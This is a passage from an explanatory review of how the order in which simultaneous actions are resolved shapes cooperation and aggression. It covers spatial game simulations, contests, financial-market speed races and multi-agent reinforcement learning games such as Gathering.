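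The first few updates suggest why. Let b = 1.9, and let players also play against themselves, as in Huberman and Glance's simulation. The lone defector scores 8 × 1.9 = 15.2, its neighbours score 8 and all other cooperators score 9. If everyone updates together, the eight neighbours become defectors, and the next update enlarges their block to 5 by 5. A defector in the middle of a side now scores only 5.7, while the cooperator facing it scores 6. Cooperators therefore win back the middle of each side, although defectors keep spreading from the corners. If players update one at a time, the block probably grows with ragged edges, so cooperators would have fewer straight sides to win back.

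Huberman and Glance also tested players that updated one at a time but used out-of-date scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived. Cooperation in their simulation could therefore last without the players all updating at once.

Huberman and Glance had tested only one combination of payoffs, as Grilo and Correia (2007) point out in *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied with tests that varied the payoffs, the timing and how strictly players copied their best neighbour. Cooperation survived under many conditions, including some in which players updated one at a time. But Nowak and his colleagues presented their results as pictures of the grid, so it was hard to tell how much the timing had changed the level of cooperation.

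Grilo and Correia measured this on an 80-by-80 grid. At each step, every player had the same probability α of updating, so α = 1 meant that all players updated together and a low α meant that few did. They also varied how players imitate. If Gᵢ is player i's average score, a player cooperates next with probability

P(cooperate) = (sum of Gᵢᵐ over cooperators) / (sum of Gᵢᵐ over everyone)

Both sums cover the player and its neighbours. Suppose only two of them score above zero, a cooperator with 4 and a defector with 5. The player then cooperates 44% of the time when m = 1 and about 10% of the time when m = 10. In the limit as m grows, it always copies the defector.

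The effect of timing depended on m. Updating fewer players at once tended to reduce cooperation when players nearly always copied the best scorer, as Huberman and Glance had found, but tended to increase it when copying was less strict. Testing only the two extremes of timing could also be misleading. With m = 8 and b = 1.35, the share of cooperators differed by only 0.022 between α = 1 and α = 0.1, but by 0.231 between α = 1 and α = 0.5.

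A year later, Grilo and Correia, in *The Influence of Asynchronous Dynamics in the Spatial Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, extended the tests to other networks of players. In the great majority of cases, cooperation rose as fewer players updated at once. Cooperation fell only when players made very few errors in copying the best scorer.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, simulated 10,000 players across many two-player games and concluded that timing effects are "the exception rather than the rule". Timing made virtually no difference under the replicator rule, in which a player looks at one random neighbour and may copy it only if that neighbour scored higher. When players always copied the best scorer, timing made an important difference in only one region of games. That region was mostly Snowdrift games, which have the same structure as Chicken, but it also included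 the game Huberman and Glance had used.

Roca and colleagues therefore found timing effects to be rarer than Grilo and Correia did, perhaps because Grilo and Correia's players could copy a neighbour that had scored worse than themselves. Both groups found that the effect of timing depends on how players imitate, so Huberman and Glance's result does not show that acting one at a time generally destroys cooperation.

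Timing can matter in games about aggression too. In Hawk-Dove simulations on the website EvoLudo, players can randomise between the two actions. Placing them on a grid lowers their average probability of cooperating from about 30% to about 10% when they all update together, but raises it when they update at different times. When the actions themselves happen at different times in a repeated game, cooperation is typically harder to evolve, according to *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025).

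These players evolve or copy successful neighbours, whereas reinforcement learners adjust to their own rewards, so the dispute is not a basis for predicting whether switching from simultaneous moves to a shuffled order would make learning agents more or less aggressive. It does show that results found under one kind of timing may not hold under another.

### The arbitrariness a rule adds

Radax and Rengs object to simultaneous updating partly because it requires a conflict resolution rule. If two people in a model want to move into the same vacant house, the programmer needs a rule to decide who gets it. Often nothing in real life corresponds to this rule, so it adds an arbitrary assumption and another setting to adjust. Radax and Rengs also argue that most social processes are not synchronized, and that letting agents act at different times usually describes them better.

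A program that handles agents one at a time must put them in some order, and experiments show that the choice of order can matter greatly. One comparison was between shuffling the agents afresh at each step and drawing them at random, returning each to the pool after its draw. But in Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, where agents move if too few neighbours share their colour, the two methods gave nearly the same results over 100 runs for each level of tolerance.

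Radax and Rengs then tested Joshua Epstein's Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma, in which agents wander around, play against those they meet, reproduce if they do well and die if they do badly. They also varied whether all agents completed one activity before anyone began the next, or each agent completed all its activities in turn. In the simplest setting, the four combinations gave similar numbers of cooperators and defectors after 1,000 periods. When they limited agents' lifespans and cut the payoff for mutual cooperation from 5 to 1, changing either choice could make the population die out in almost all runs.

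The difference between the two models may come from how much agents depend on one another. In Schelling's model, an agent can usually move regardless of what the others do, whereas the payoff from a Prisoner's Dilemma always depends on the other player. Agents that compete for food or attack each other are closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Radax and Rengs recommend checking how sensitive a model is to the order of events, and the same check is useful when a simulator processes moves simultaneously and settles conflicts at random.

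### What lotteries can and cannot guarantee

Economists study lotteries of this kind in *mechanism design*, the theory of how to choose rules when participants pursue their own interests. A standard method for allocating indivisible items is *random serial dictatorship*. Each agent submits a ranked list of the items it wants. The program puts the agents in random order, then gives each in turn the remaining item it ranked highest.

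The method is fair before the draw, because every agent has the same chance of each place in the order. It also gives agents no reason to misstate their preferences. An agent's list cannot affect its place in the order or what earlier agents take, and an honest list gets it the best item left when its turn comes.

A simulator that shuffles the order of execution resembles this method, but agents usually submit one action instead of a ranked list. Suppose two agents can each try to take one of two apples, worth 1 and 0.6. With ranked lists, both honestly rank the larger apple first, and each earns 0.8 on average. With a single action, an agent that goes for the larger apple and loses the draw has no second choice and gets nothing. If the other agent always goes for the larger apple, it is therefore better to defer and take the smaller one, which earns 0.6 instead of an average of 0.5. In the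 symmetric equilibrium, each agent goes for the larger apple 87.5% of the time and earns about 0.56 on average.

Letting losers choose again, as both Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do, brings a simulator closer to random serial dictatorship. An agent that lost the draw at the contested cell could still take its outside option. A collision would then be worth (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 to each agent instead of 0.5, and no value would be wasted. But contesting would become the better choice for any item worth even slightly more than the outside option, so the agents' contesting rate would measure only their preference for the item.

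The guarantees of random serial dictatorship apply to a single division of the items, in which each agent has one place in the order. In a simulator, agents choose how often to enter the lottery. Suppose one item appears at each of 100 steps, and agent 1 tries for every item while agent 2 tries for half of them. Agent 1 gets 50 items unopposed and wins about 25 of the other 50, or about 75 in all. Agent 2 gets about 25. Agent 1 ends up with about three times as many items, even though every draw is fair, because it enters more often.

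Honesty can also stop being the best strategy when items remain from one step to the next. Suppose agent 1 values a red apple at 1 and a green apple at 0.9, while agent 2 wants only the green one. Each agent can take one apple per step, and the first random draw lets agent 1 go first. If only that step counted, agent 1 would take the red apple, and agent 2 would get the green one. With a second step, agent 1 does better by taking the green apple first, because agent 2 will leave the red one. Agent 1 then collects both apples and earns 1.9 instead of 1, and agent 2 gets nothing.

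## Priority that agents can win by position, strength or speed

Under a fair lottery, agents have no reason to prepare for a collision, because nothing they do beforehand changes their odds of winning. Other rules give the item to the agent that is better placed, stronger or faster. When agents can influence their position, strength or speed, they compete for that advantage, and their losses from competing can be as large as the item's value.

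### Position in a soccer game

Littman tested learning agents on a small version of soccer. Two players stand on different squares of a four-by-five grid, and one of them has the ball. At each step, each player chooses to move one square in any of four directions or stand still, and the program carries out the two moves in random order. A player scores by carrying the ball into its goal. The players then return to their starting squares, and the ball goes to one of them at random.

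A player that tries to enter an occupied square stays where it is, and the player already there gets the ball.

- If A runs into a square where B is standing, B always gets the ball.
- If both run for the same empty square, the one whose move comes first gets there and the other runs into it, so A keeps the ball half the time.
- If B runs into A while A is standing still, A keeps the ball.

B can therefore win the ball only by standing in A's way, not by attacking A. Littman writes that a good defensive move is "to stand where the other player wants to go".

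The rule makes predictable attackers easy to stop. Suppose A has two routes to the goal and B can stand in only one. If A always takes the same route, B can learn to stand there, and A never scores. If A picks a route at random each time, it scores half the time whatever B does. In Littman's game, too, a defender can block any deterministic attack indefinitely.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each. Two came from ordinary Q-learning, which produces deterministic policies. The other two came from *minimax-Q*, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a, o) for each combination of its own action a and the opponent's action o. It values a state by the best average result it can guarantee:

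V(s) = max over π of [ min over o of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, o) ]

Here π is a list of probabilities for the agent's own actions, so the best choice may be random. The worst-case assumption is the same one that made agents stand still in the shared-goal grid game, but it suits soccer better because one player's gain is the other's loss.

Littman trained two policies with each method, one against an opponent that moved at random and one against another learner of the same kind. He then froze the policies and tested each against a random player, a hand-written program and a "challenger". The challenger was a new Q-learner trained to beat that frozen policy. The table shows the percentage of completed games each policy won.

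| Policy | Against a random player | Against the hand-written program | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against a random player | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against a random player | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The Q-learner with the best result against the hand-written program never scored against its challenger, because its attack was predictable and the challenger learned where to stand to block it. Littman found that this Q-learner had learned, by luck, a perfect defence against the hand-written program. Its defence also held up fairly well against the challenger, which beat it about 1,200 times in 100,000 steps, compared with 5,500 times for the other Q-learner.

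The minimax-Q policies should have won half their games against any challenger, since the game is symmetric. Littman attributes the shortfall to training that ended before the policies were optimal.

The zeros also depend on freezing the policies. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recounts the objection that an agent that kept learning could change its route once an opponent began to exploit it. The shape of the grid matters too. Another researcher proposed hexagonal cells because play on the square grid tended to stay in the middle of the field.

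Littman did not vary the rule, but the example with two routes suggests what changing it would do. Suppose that when A runs into B, a coin toss determines whether A gets through. An attacker that always takes the same route then scores half the time against a perfect blocker, instead of never, and one that picks at random scores three-quarters of the time. Unpredictability now adds 25 percentage points to A's chance of scoring instead of 50. Blocking also becomes less effective, though B still has good reason to do it.

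### Strength and the cost of effort

Under a rule based on strength, agents can spend effort to improve their chances. The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who in 1980 described two people spending money to win a political favour. Suppose the prize is worth V, and agents 1 and 2 spend x and y. Agent 1 wins with probability

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

and both lose what they spent. The number r measures how decisive spending is. An agent that spends twice as much as its rival wins two-thirds of the time when r = 1 and four-fifths of the time when r = 2. When r = 0, spending makes no difference, and the contest is a coin toss.

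Agent 1's expected payoff is V xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ) − x. It should keep spending until one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings:

V r xʳ⁻¹ yʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)² = 1

If both agents spend the same amount (y = x), the left side simplifies to rV/(4x), so each spends x = rV/4. Together they spend rV/2, a share r/2 of the prize, yet each still wins only half the time. The table shows the results for V = 1.

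| Decisiveness r | Each agent spends | Share of the prize spent | Each agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 25% | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% | 0 |

The formula fails when r is above 2, as Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) explain in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*. Under the formula, the agents would together spend more than the prize is worth, and either could do better by spending nothing. But if one spends nothing, the other needs to spend only a tiny amount to win, which gives the first a reason to compete again. The agents therefore have to randomize their spending. Their total spending still cannot exceed the prize on average, because each can avoid a loss by spending nothing.

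If the higher spender always wins a prize worth V, two agents in equilibrium each spend a random amount drawn uniformly between 0 and V. An agent that spends x wins with probability x/V, so its expected winnings equal its spending. Each agent spends V/2 on average, so together they spend the full value of the prize on average.

Baye and colleagues compare the theory with a laboratory experiment by Edward Millner and Michael Pratt in which people competed for an $8 prize. With r = 1, participants together spent 56% of the prize, close to the predicted 50%. With r = 3, they spent 84%, far below the 150% that the formula would give but consistent with the corrected theory. Because the participants were people, the results do not show how quickly learning programs would reach such spending levels.

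Agents can start yielding to each other again when competing for the contested cell takes effort that lowers their payoff. Suppose they choose their effort only after both have gone for the item, and an agent that goes alone gets it without effort. A collision is then worth X = 0.5 − r/4 to each agent. When r is below 1.2, X exceeds the outside option of 0.2, so both agents always go. Above 1.2, they sometimes yield. At r = 2, X is 0, and in the symmetric equilibrium each agent goes 80% of the time, as under mutual blocking. Effort lowers the value of a collision as injuries do in Hawk-Dove, except that the agents choose how much to lose.

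An early advantage can settle later conflicts without a fight. Suppose r = 1 and an earlier win makes agent 1's effort count double. If both agents compete, each puts in about 0.22 of effort. Agent 1 wins two-thirds of the time and earns 0.44 on average, while agent 2 earns 0.11. Agent 2 does better by taking its outside option of 0.2, which leaves agent 1 the whole item without any effort. Someone reading a log of only these later steps would see agent 1 always taking and agent 2 always deferring, but couldn't tell from it that an earlier win had caused this.

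### Support and standoffs in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, players gain strength by getting help. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. According to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), every unit has a strength of one, and only one unit can occupy a province. If two units of equal strength try to enter the same province, both stay where they are. This outcome, called a standoff, is the same as mutual blocking.

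A unit can break the tie by giving up its own move to support another, which adds one to the other unit's strength. For example, if France moves an army from Marseilles into Burgundy with support from Gascony, the attack has a strength of two and drives out an unsupported German army. The German army must retreat, or leave the game if it has nowhere to go. The outcome doesn't depend on chance, so an advantage of one unit always wins.

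Support moves the conflict to an earlier decision, whether to commit a second army. Suppose two players each have one army next to an empty province worth 1 and a second army that can either support the attack or earn 0.2 elsewhere. If only one player uses support, that player gets the province. If both do, they reach a standoff and get nothing. If neither does, they also reach a standoff, but each earns 0.2 with its second army. The payoffs match those of the contested cell under mutual blocking, with "support" in place of Go, so in the symmetric equilibrium both players often use support and get nothing.

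A third player can upset this balance, since units may support another country's attack. Players therefore have reason to build alliances, and they negotiate before every turn. Their promises are not binding, so an ally's army may stay at home or support the enemy.

The rules also give players a reason to attack units they cannot defeat. An attack on a supporting unit cancels its support even if the attack fails, unless it comes from the province the support is directed against, in which case the attacker has to drive the supporter out. A player can use one army's move to reduce the strength of an attack elsewhere by one. This failed attack may therefore count as aggression just as much as a successful one.

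### Staged aggression between robots

Animals often settle contests through displays before anyone gets hurt. Richard Vaughan and colleagues adapted the idea for robots that meet in a narrow passage, and Mitra and Shell tested several versions in *Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation*. Their two robots, each 33 centimetres wide, made repeated trips through a passage about 53 centimetres wide. They could not pass each other inside, so they needed a rule for which one would back out.

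In the main version of staged aggression, the robots bump, back off and drive forward until they bump again. Each robot backs off less the further it has come through the passage, so the one that has come further tends to gain ground with each bump until it pushes the other out. This usually favours the robot that would waste more travel by retreating, but the bumping takes time. When the robots meet near the middle, they back off by similar distances, so the contest can be long and its result close to random.

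Mitra and Shell compared staged aggression with a fixed ranking, under which the lower-ranked robot always retreats. The ranking takes little time, and it did better as the passage became longer and more meetings took place near its middle. Staged aggression did better when robots met near an end, where a few bumps made the robot with less to lose retreat.

A fixed ranking can also shut one robot out. In simulations with a 30-metre passage and two 15-metre tasks, the dominant robot finished more than 15 laps in 20,000 seconds while the other finished none. With staged aggression, the two finished almost the same number of laps. When both tasks were 30 metres long, switching from the ranking to staged aggression doubled the lower-ranked robot's laps without greatly reducing the dominant robot's.

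Shorter displays can save much of the time a full contest takes. In one version, a robot measures whether it is gaining or losing ground and gives up if it is losing. After a single exchange, this measure matched the outcome of a full contest about 90% of the time, and more exchanges made it more accurate. In another version, the robots measure nothing, and both back off by random distances until one leaves the passage. This suits robots with few sensors but takes a long time.

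These robots followed written instructions and shared a goal, so the experiments show how well each convention works but not what selfish agents would learn. Because the robot that has come further usually wins, a selfish agent would have reason to exploit the convention by rushing into the passage early or backing off less than its progress justifies. Mitra and Shell point out that even a cooperative robot could benefit from changing when it enters, for example by adding a wait to its route to avoid meeting another robot in the passage.

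### Speed in financial markets

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a firm has offered to sell a share for £10.00, and public news then raises the share's value to £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other traders try to buy at the old price. If a buyer's message arrives first, the buyer gains 2 pence at the firm's expense. Traders call this *sniping*, and economists call the wider practice *latency arbitrage*.

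The exchange handles these messages much as a simulator's loop handles agents, but traders can pay for an earlier place by buying faster connections and putting their computers next to the exchange's. If they all become equally fast, each has the same chance of winning as before, despite the spending. Firms that offer shares for sale also have to charge more to cover their losses from sniping.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015. The messages included failed purchases and late cancellations. Ordinary market data leave out these failed attempts, so they show who won but not whether anyone else was racing.

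The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and the six most active firms won 82% of them. The first message to reach the exchange usually won, but in about 4% of races, random delays inside the exchange let a message that arrived slightly later win instead.

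A typical race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets, and that eliminating them would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from London. It measures what traders could win in the races and excludes what they spend on becoming faster.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose replacing continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together at a single price. Such an auction resembles a simulator that collects every agent's action before applying any of them, and it settles conflicts mainly by price.

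In the example, the firm would have until the end of the period to cancel its offer. If it missed that deadline, the traders who wanted the share would have to outbid one another, which would push the price toward £10.02 and leave little to gain from sniping. A lead of 10 millionths of a second would matter only if the news came just before the period ended. With periods of a tenth of a second and news at random moments, that would happen about one time in 10,000.

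A laboratory experiment reported in *Experiments in high-frequency trading* (Aldrich and López Vargas, 2019) supports the proposal. It compared the two ways of trading and let participants buy technology that reduced their delay. Under batch auctions, participants spent less on speed and traded in a less predatory way, and trading costs were lower. This is one of the clearest cases in which changing the rule for ordering actions changed both aggression and investment in speed, although the participants were people and the two designs also set prices differently.

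Evidence from a real exchange is less consistent. In March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange made the opposite change, replacing batch auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. Citadel Securities, a trading firm with an interest in the outcome, reports in *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) that the number of shares on offer near the market price more than doubled and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Other research on the same switch found fewer shares on offer and higher trading costs. The five-second batches were also fifty times as long as the example Budish and colleagues give, so the switch is an imperfect test of their proposal.

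A simulator that carried out each action as soon as it arrived would create the same kind of race. An agent with a small, fast network might win conflicts against one that made better decisions more slowly. Giving every agent the same time to choose and processing the actions together removes this advantage.

### Selling priority

A platform can also let traders bid for priority directly. Arbitrum, a network that processes cryptocurrency transactions, used to handle them in order of arrival. Because of random delays, being slightly faster did not guarantee arriving first, so traders sent many copies of the same transaction and hoped that one would. Copies that arrived too late failed but still cost a fee.

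Sending copies is similar to Tullock's contest with r = 1. If every copy is equally likely to arrive first, a trader that sends x of the x + y copies wins with probability x/(x + y). Two equal traders would therefore each spend a quarter of the prize on fees.

In April 2025, Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctions an "express lane" for each minute. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, compared Arbitrum with similar networks before and after the change. Duplicate transactions fell and the platform's revenue rose, as their model had predicted. Traders without priority failed more often when they competed for the same opportunity.

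Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025) judge the express lane less favourably in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*. The share of all transactions that failed fell only from 13.83% to 12.61%, and 30.49% of those in the express lane still failed. Three bidders won 99.74% of the auctions. One of them, a service that resells access, became dominant in February 2026, and the price of a minute in the express lane then dropped from between about 10 and 30 dollars to less than 6.

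Both findings can be true. Capponi and Zhu counted bursts of identical transactions and used other networks to account for market-wide changes. Messias and Ferreira Torres counted all failures, on Arbitrum alone. A trader with priority can still fail because, for example, the opportunity has gone or customers of the reselling service are competing with one another. The auction seems to have reduced one form of waste while concentrating priority among a few bidders.

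### What agents invest in

The effort agents put into a race is lost, whereas the winning bid in an auction goes to the platform, which can spend it on something else. The table compares the investments that each way of winning encourages.

| What wins the conflict | What agents gain by investing in | What they give up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the square already | Blocking likely routes and hiding their own | Steps spent guarding | Littman's trained soccer players |
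| Greater effort | Spending more than the rival | Up to the whole prize | Theory and tests with people |
| More support | Allies, and attacks on the rival's supporters | Moves the supporters could have made | The rules of Diplomacy |
| Having come further through a passage | Entering early | Time spent bumping | Programmed robots; the incentive to enter early is an inference |
| The earliest message | Faster equipment or duplicate messages | The cost of equipment and fees | Records from London and Arbitrum |
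| The highest bid | Money and better estimates of what priority is worth | The payment, which the platform keeps | Records from Arbitrum |

Only the soccer players were reinforcement learners, and Littman trained them under a single rule. The other evidence shows which actions can be advantageous, or what people and programmed machines do, so learning agents may respond differently.

If agents learn to make these investments, much of their competition will take place before any collision. Suppose two agents are ten steps away from an apple. If the better-positioned agent has priority, one may hurry to a doorway and block it. If the stronger agent has priority, both may first make a detour to collect armour. Researchers who count only attempts to enter the apple's cell would miss the blocking and the time lost to the detour. Comparing these runs with matched runs of each agent alone would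 reveal both.

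## Attack actions and the order in which they are settled

An agent that can shoot doesn't need to reach the doorway first. It can shoot its rival and collect the apples alone. In grid games with an attack action, a shot usually removes its target from the map for a fixed number of steps.

When two agents fire at each other in the same step, the conflict resolution rule determines whether both leave the game or only one does. The rule also has to determine what happens when an agent fires at a target that is picking up an apple or moving out of the line of fire in the same step.

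### A first-strike example

Suppose two agents stand near some apples, and each chooses to collect or to fire. If both collect, each gets a payoff of 1. An agent that fires on a collector gets 0.8, because it loses time aiming, although it then has the apples to itself. These payoffs are made up for illustration.

If the program settles all actions together, a collector that is hit keeps the 0.2 it picked up in that step, and two agents that fire at each other both leave the game and get nothing. If the program executes actions in random order, the collector acts before the shot half the time, so it gets 0.1 on average. When both agents fire, whichever fires first gets 0.8 and the other gets 0, an average of 0.4 each.

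| The agent's action | The rival's action | Payoff if settled together | Average payoff in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Collect | 1 | 1 |
| Fire | Collect | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Collect | Fire | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fire | Fire | 0 | 0.4 |

When the program settles the actions together, collecting earns an agent more whatever its rival does, so it is the dominant action. When the order is random, an agent still does best to collect if its rival collects, but it does best to fire if its rival fires. Mutual firing therefore becomes a second equilibrium, although each agent earns 0.6 less than when both collect.

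Let q be the probability that the rival fires. When actions are settled in random order, collecting yields 1 − 0.9q on average and firing yields 0.8 − 0.4q. The two are equal at q = 0.4, so firing is better once an agent expects its rival to fire more than 40% of the time. Firing helps here because it has an even chance of stopping the rival's shot. When both shots count, firing offers no protection within the step.

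The same learners could therefore learn opposite habits depending on the rule. Suppose two agents start by firing half the time. If the program settles their actions together, collecting earns 0.6 on average and firing earns 0.4, so both learn to collect. If it settles them in random order, collecting earns 0.55 and firing earns 0.6, so both learn to fire. If the agents had started by firing 30% of the time, they would have learned to collect under either rule.

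Under fixed priority, agent 1 always acts first and so wins every duel, yet both agents are likely to settle on collecting. If agent 1 fires, agent 2 gets nothing whatever it does. If agent 1 collects, agent 2 does better by collecting too. Agent 2 therefore has no reason to fire, and as long as it collects, agent 1 also does better by collecting. Agent 1 would switch to firing only if agent 2 fired more than 25% of the time, which might happen while agent 2 is exploring.

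### Gathering

Several later games with beams build on Gathering, the game that *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used to study how conflict arises between learning agents. Two players move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they take. Each apple reappears after a set number of frames. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove a player from the game for a set time. Neither firing nor being hit directly changes a player's score, so the only reason to fire is to have more apples to oneself.

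Each agent learned independently with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each action. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps at different settings of two delays: how long apples took to reappear and how long a removed player stayed away.

Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of times agents fired, divided by the time both agents were in play. The measure includes shots that missed. Agents fired often when apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less often when apples were plentiful or removal was short. Leibo and colleagues graph the rates and describe the direction of the effects, but give no percentages. The differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

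Both delays affect how much an agent gains by removing its rival. Suppose one apple appears every ten steps and two agents share the supply equally. Removing the rival for 25 steps gives the shooter 1.25 extra apples on average, while removing it for 5 steps gives only 0.25. If apples reappear faster than one agent can collect them, the shooter gains nothing by removing its rival. Leibo and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack when apples were very plentiful.

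With the game unchanged, the learner's settings also affected how often it fired.

- Agents that gave more weight to future rewards fired more, since the benefit of removing a rival comes later.
- Agents with larger networks fired more. Leibo and colleagues suggest that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples.
- Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less. The explanation Leibo and colleagues offer is that extra experience helps an agent dodge more than it helps it aim.

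Leibo and colleagues then paired agents from peaceful settings with agents from aggressive ones and estimated the payoffs T, R, S and P, treating firing as equivalent to the move "go" in Chicken. They distinguish two motives to attack. *Greed* means T > R, so attacking a peaceful agent pays more than mutual peace. *Fear* means P > S, so mutual attack pays more than staying peaceful under attack. Chicken has only greed, the Prisoner's Dilemma has both, and a third game, Stag Hunt, has only fear. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

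They explain the fear by noting that two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. Neither would have had that time if their shots had usually removed both at once, so one agent usually survived an exchange, as in the random-order version of the first-strike example. This doesn't identify the rule, however, because the agents may seldom have landed their final hits in the same step.

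### Keeping others away from a shared resource

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) added a resource that agents can destroy by taking too much. An apple is more likely to grow back if other apples remain nearby. The chance per step is 10% with more than four apples within two squares and 1% with one or two. If no apples remain nearby, none grow back until the next episode. A single hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

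Training went through three phases. At first, agents wandered and collected apples by chance. They found no benefit in shooting and quickly learned to avoid it. After about 900 episodes, they had become so good at harvesting that they exhausted the apples, and their harvest fell to less than half of what they had collected when acting at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned to shoot rivals, initially when apples were very scarce and later when there were more. The total harvest then recovered to slightly above its original level because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time.

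Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam, and these agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. This comparison shows that access to an attack changed how the group used the resource, but not whether the order of shots mattered.

In another experiment, only one agent in twelve could shoot. It learned to guard a small territory, harvested there without exhausting the apples, and collected more than the others. The order of shots cannot explain this result, since nobody could shoot back. But the order in which shots and harvesting were settled could still decide whether an intruder got an apple in the step when it was hit.

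When every agent could shoot, rewards were more unequal on maps whose regions had a single entrance, because one agent could keep the others out. The agent that learned to do this first got most of the apples for a long time. On a map with equally productive regions, the others eventually caught up, but on one with an especially productive region they never did. No agent had this advantage on maps with extra entrances or no inner walls.

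Late in training, agents that shot earned more than agents that didn't, however many others shot. The group's average reward was highest when seven agents did not shoot. Individual incentives therefore led to more shooting than was best for the group, even though some shooting had helped to preserve the apples.

### What the simulators document

Neither Leibo and colleagues nor Perolat and colleagues say what happens when two agents fire at each other in the same step. Both papers say the current state and joint action determine the next state, which is true of any Markov game and consistent with every rule in the first-strike example. Leibo and colleagues mention that two players may move onto the same apple at once, but don't specify who gets it.

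*DeepMind Lab2D* (Beattie, Köppe and colleagues, 2020) describes a general tool for building grid games. The tool extends an internal system that supported many earlier DeepMind projects. But Leibo and colleagues do not name the engine behind Gathering, so Lab2D's rules may not apply to that game.

Lab2D arranges its grid in layers, and each position in a layer can hold only one piece, such as an agent. Any change that would put a piece in an occupied position fails. If the program moves two agents in the same layer to the same position one after another, only the earlier one gets in. Beattie and colleagues do not state the order in which the program applies agents' actions, and the front page of the code repository, Google DeepMind's *DeepMind Lab2D*, does not give it either.

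A designer can find a beam's target with a *raycast*, which returns the first piece along a line. The order of shots could then affect a third agent. Suppose B stands between A and C, and A fires along the line while D shoots B from the side. If D's shot removes B first, A's beam may reach C, which B would otherwise shield. The fault in Cleanup was similar, in that the first beam cleared a path for the second.

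*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) presents more than 50 multi-agent games for testing how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. The list of rules common to these games covers what agents see and how they move, but not the order in which simultaneous actions are settled. The descriptions of individual games give more detail about what a hit does than about when it takes effect.

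Under their procedure, a rule that lower player numbers win ties would affect training and tests differently. Each agent's number varied between training episodes, so an agent would win ties throughout some episodes and lose them throughout others. In a test, the agents under evaluation fill the first slots and unfamiliar agents fill the rest, so the evaluated agents would win every tie with an unfamiliar agent. It is unclear from the description of the procedure whether the program has such a rule.

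The rule could matter most in the game Commons Harvest: Partnership. Two agents start inside an area with apples and can defend its two entrances. An agent removed by a beam always returns outside. If a defender and an intruder shoot each other at an entrance and both shots count, the intruder loses only time, while the defender also loses its place inside. If the shots are instead settled in random order, the defender keeps its place half the time. Letting both shots count may therefore favour intruders, although it treats the two shots equally.

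*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds several of these games to run on graphics processors, which makes training at least 50 times faster. Its descriptions of the games specify rewards, regrowth rates and what agents observe, but give no rule for two agents that shoot each other at once. In its code example, a single step function receives every agent's action and a source of random numbers. The random numbers could set the order of the shots, but they could also be used only for other events, such as the growth of apples, so the example doesn't show whether shots are settled together or one at a time.

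When two agents shoot each other, some designs give them the same payoffs whichever shot is settled first. In SocialJax's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and a shot makes the shooter and its target compare what they hold. If one holds only cooperate tokens and the other only defect tokens, the first gets −1 and the second gets 5, whichever of them fires. Swapping the shooter and the target also leaves both payoffs unchanged in Running With Scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors that Beattie and colleagues use as an example. With three agents, the order can still decide which pair compares tokens.

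Even closely related games vary widely in their attack settings and names. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses the name "Gathering" for Perolat and colleagues' game with regrowing apples. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) uses the original Gathering with a fixed removal time. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses HarvestPatch, in which apples grow in separate patches.

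| Game | What removes an agent | Time out of play | Other limits or effects |
|---|---|---|---|
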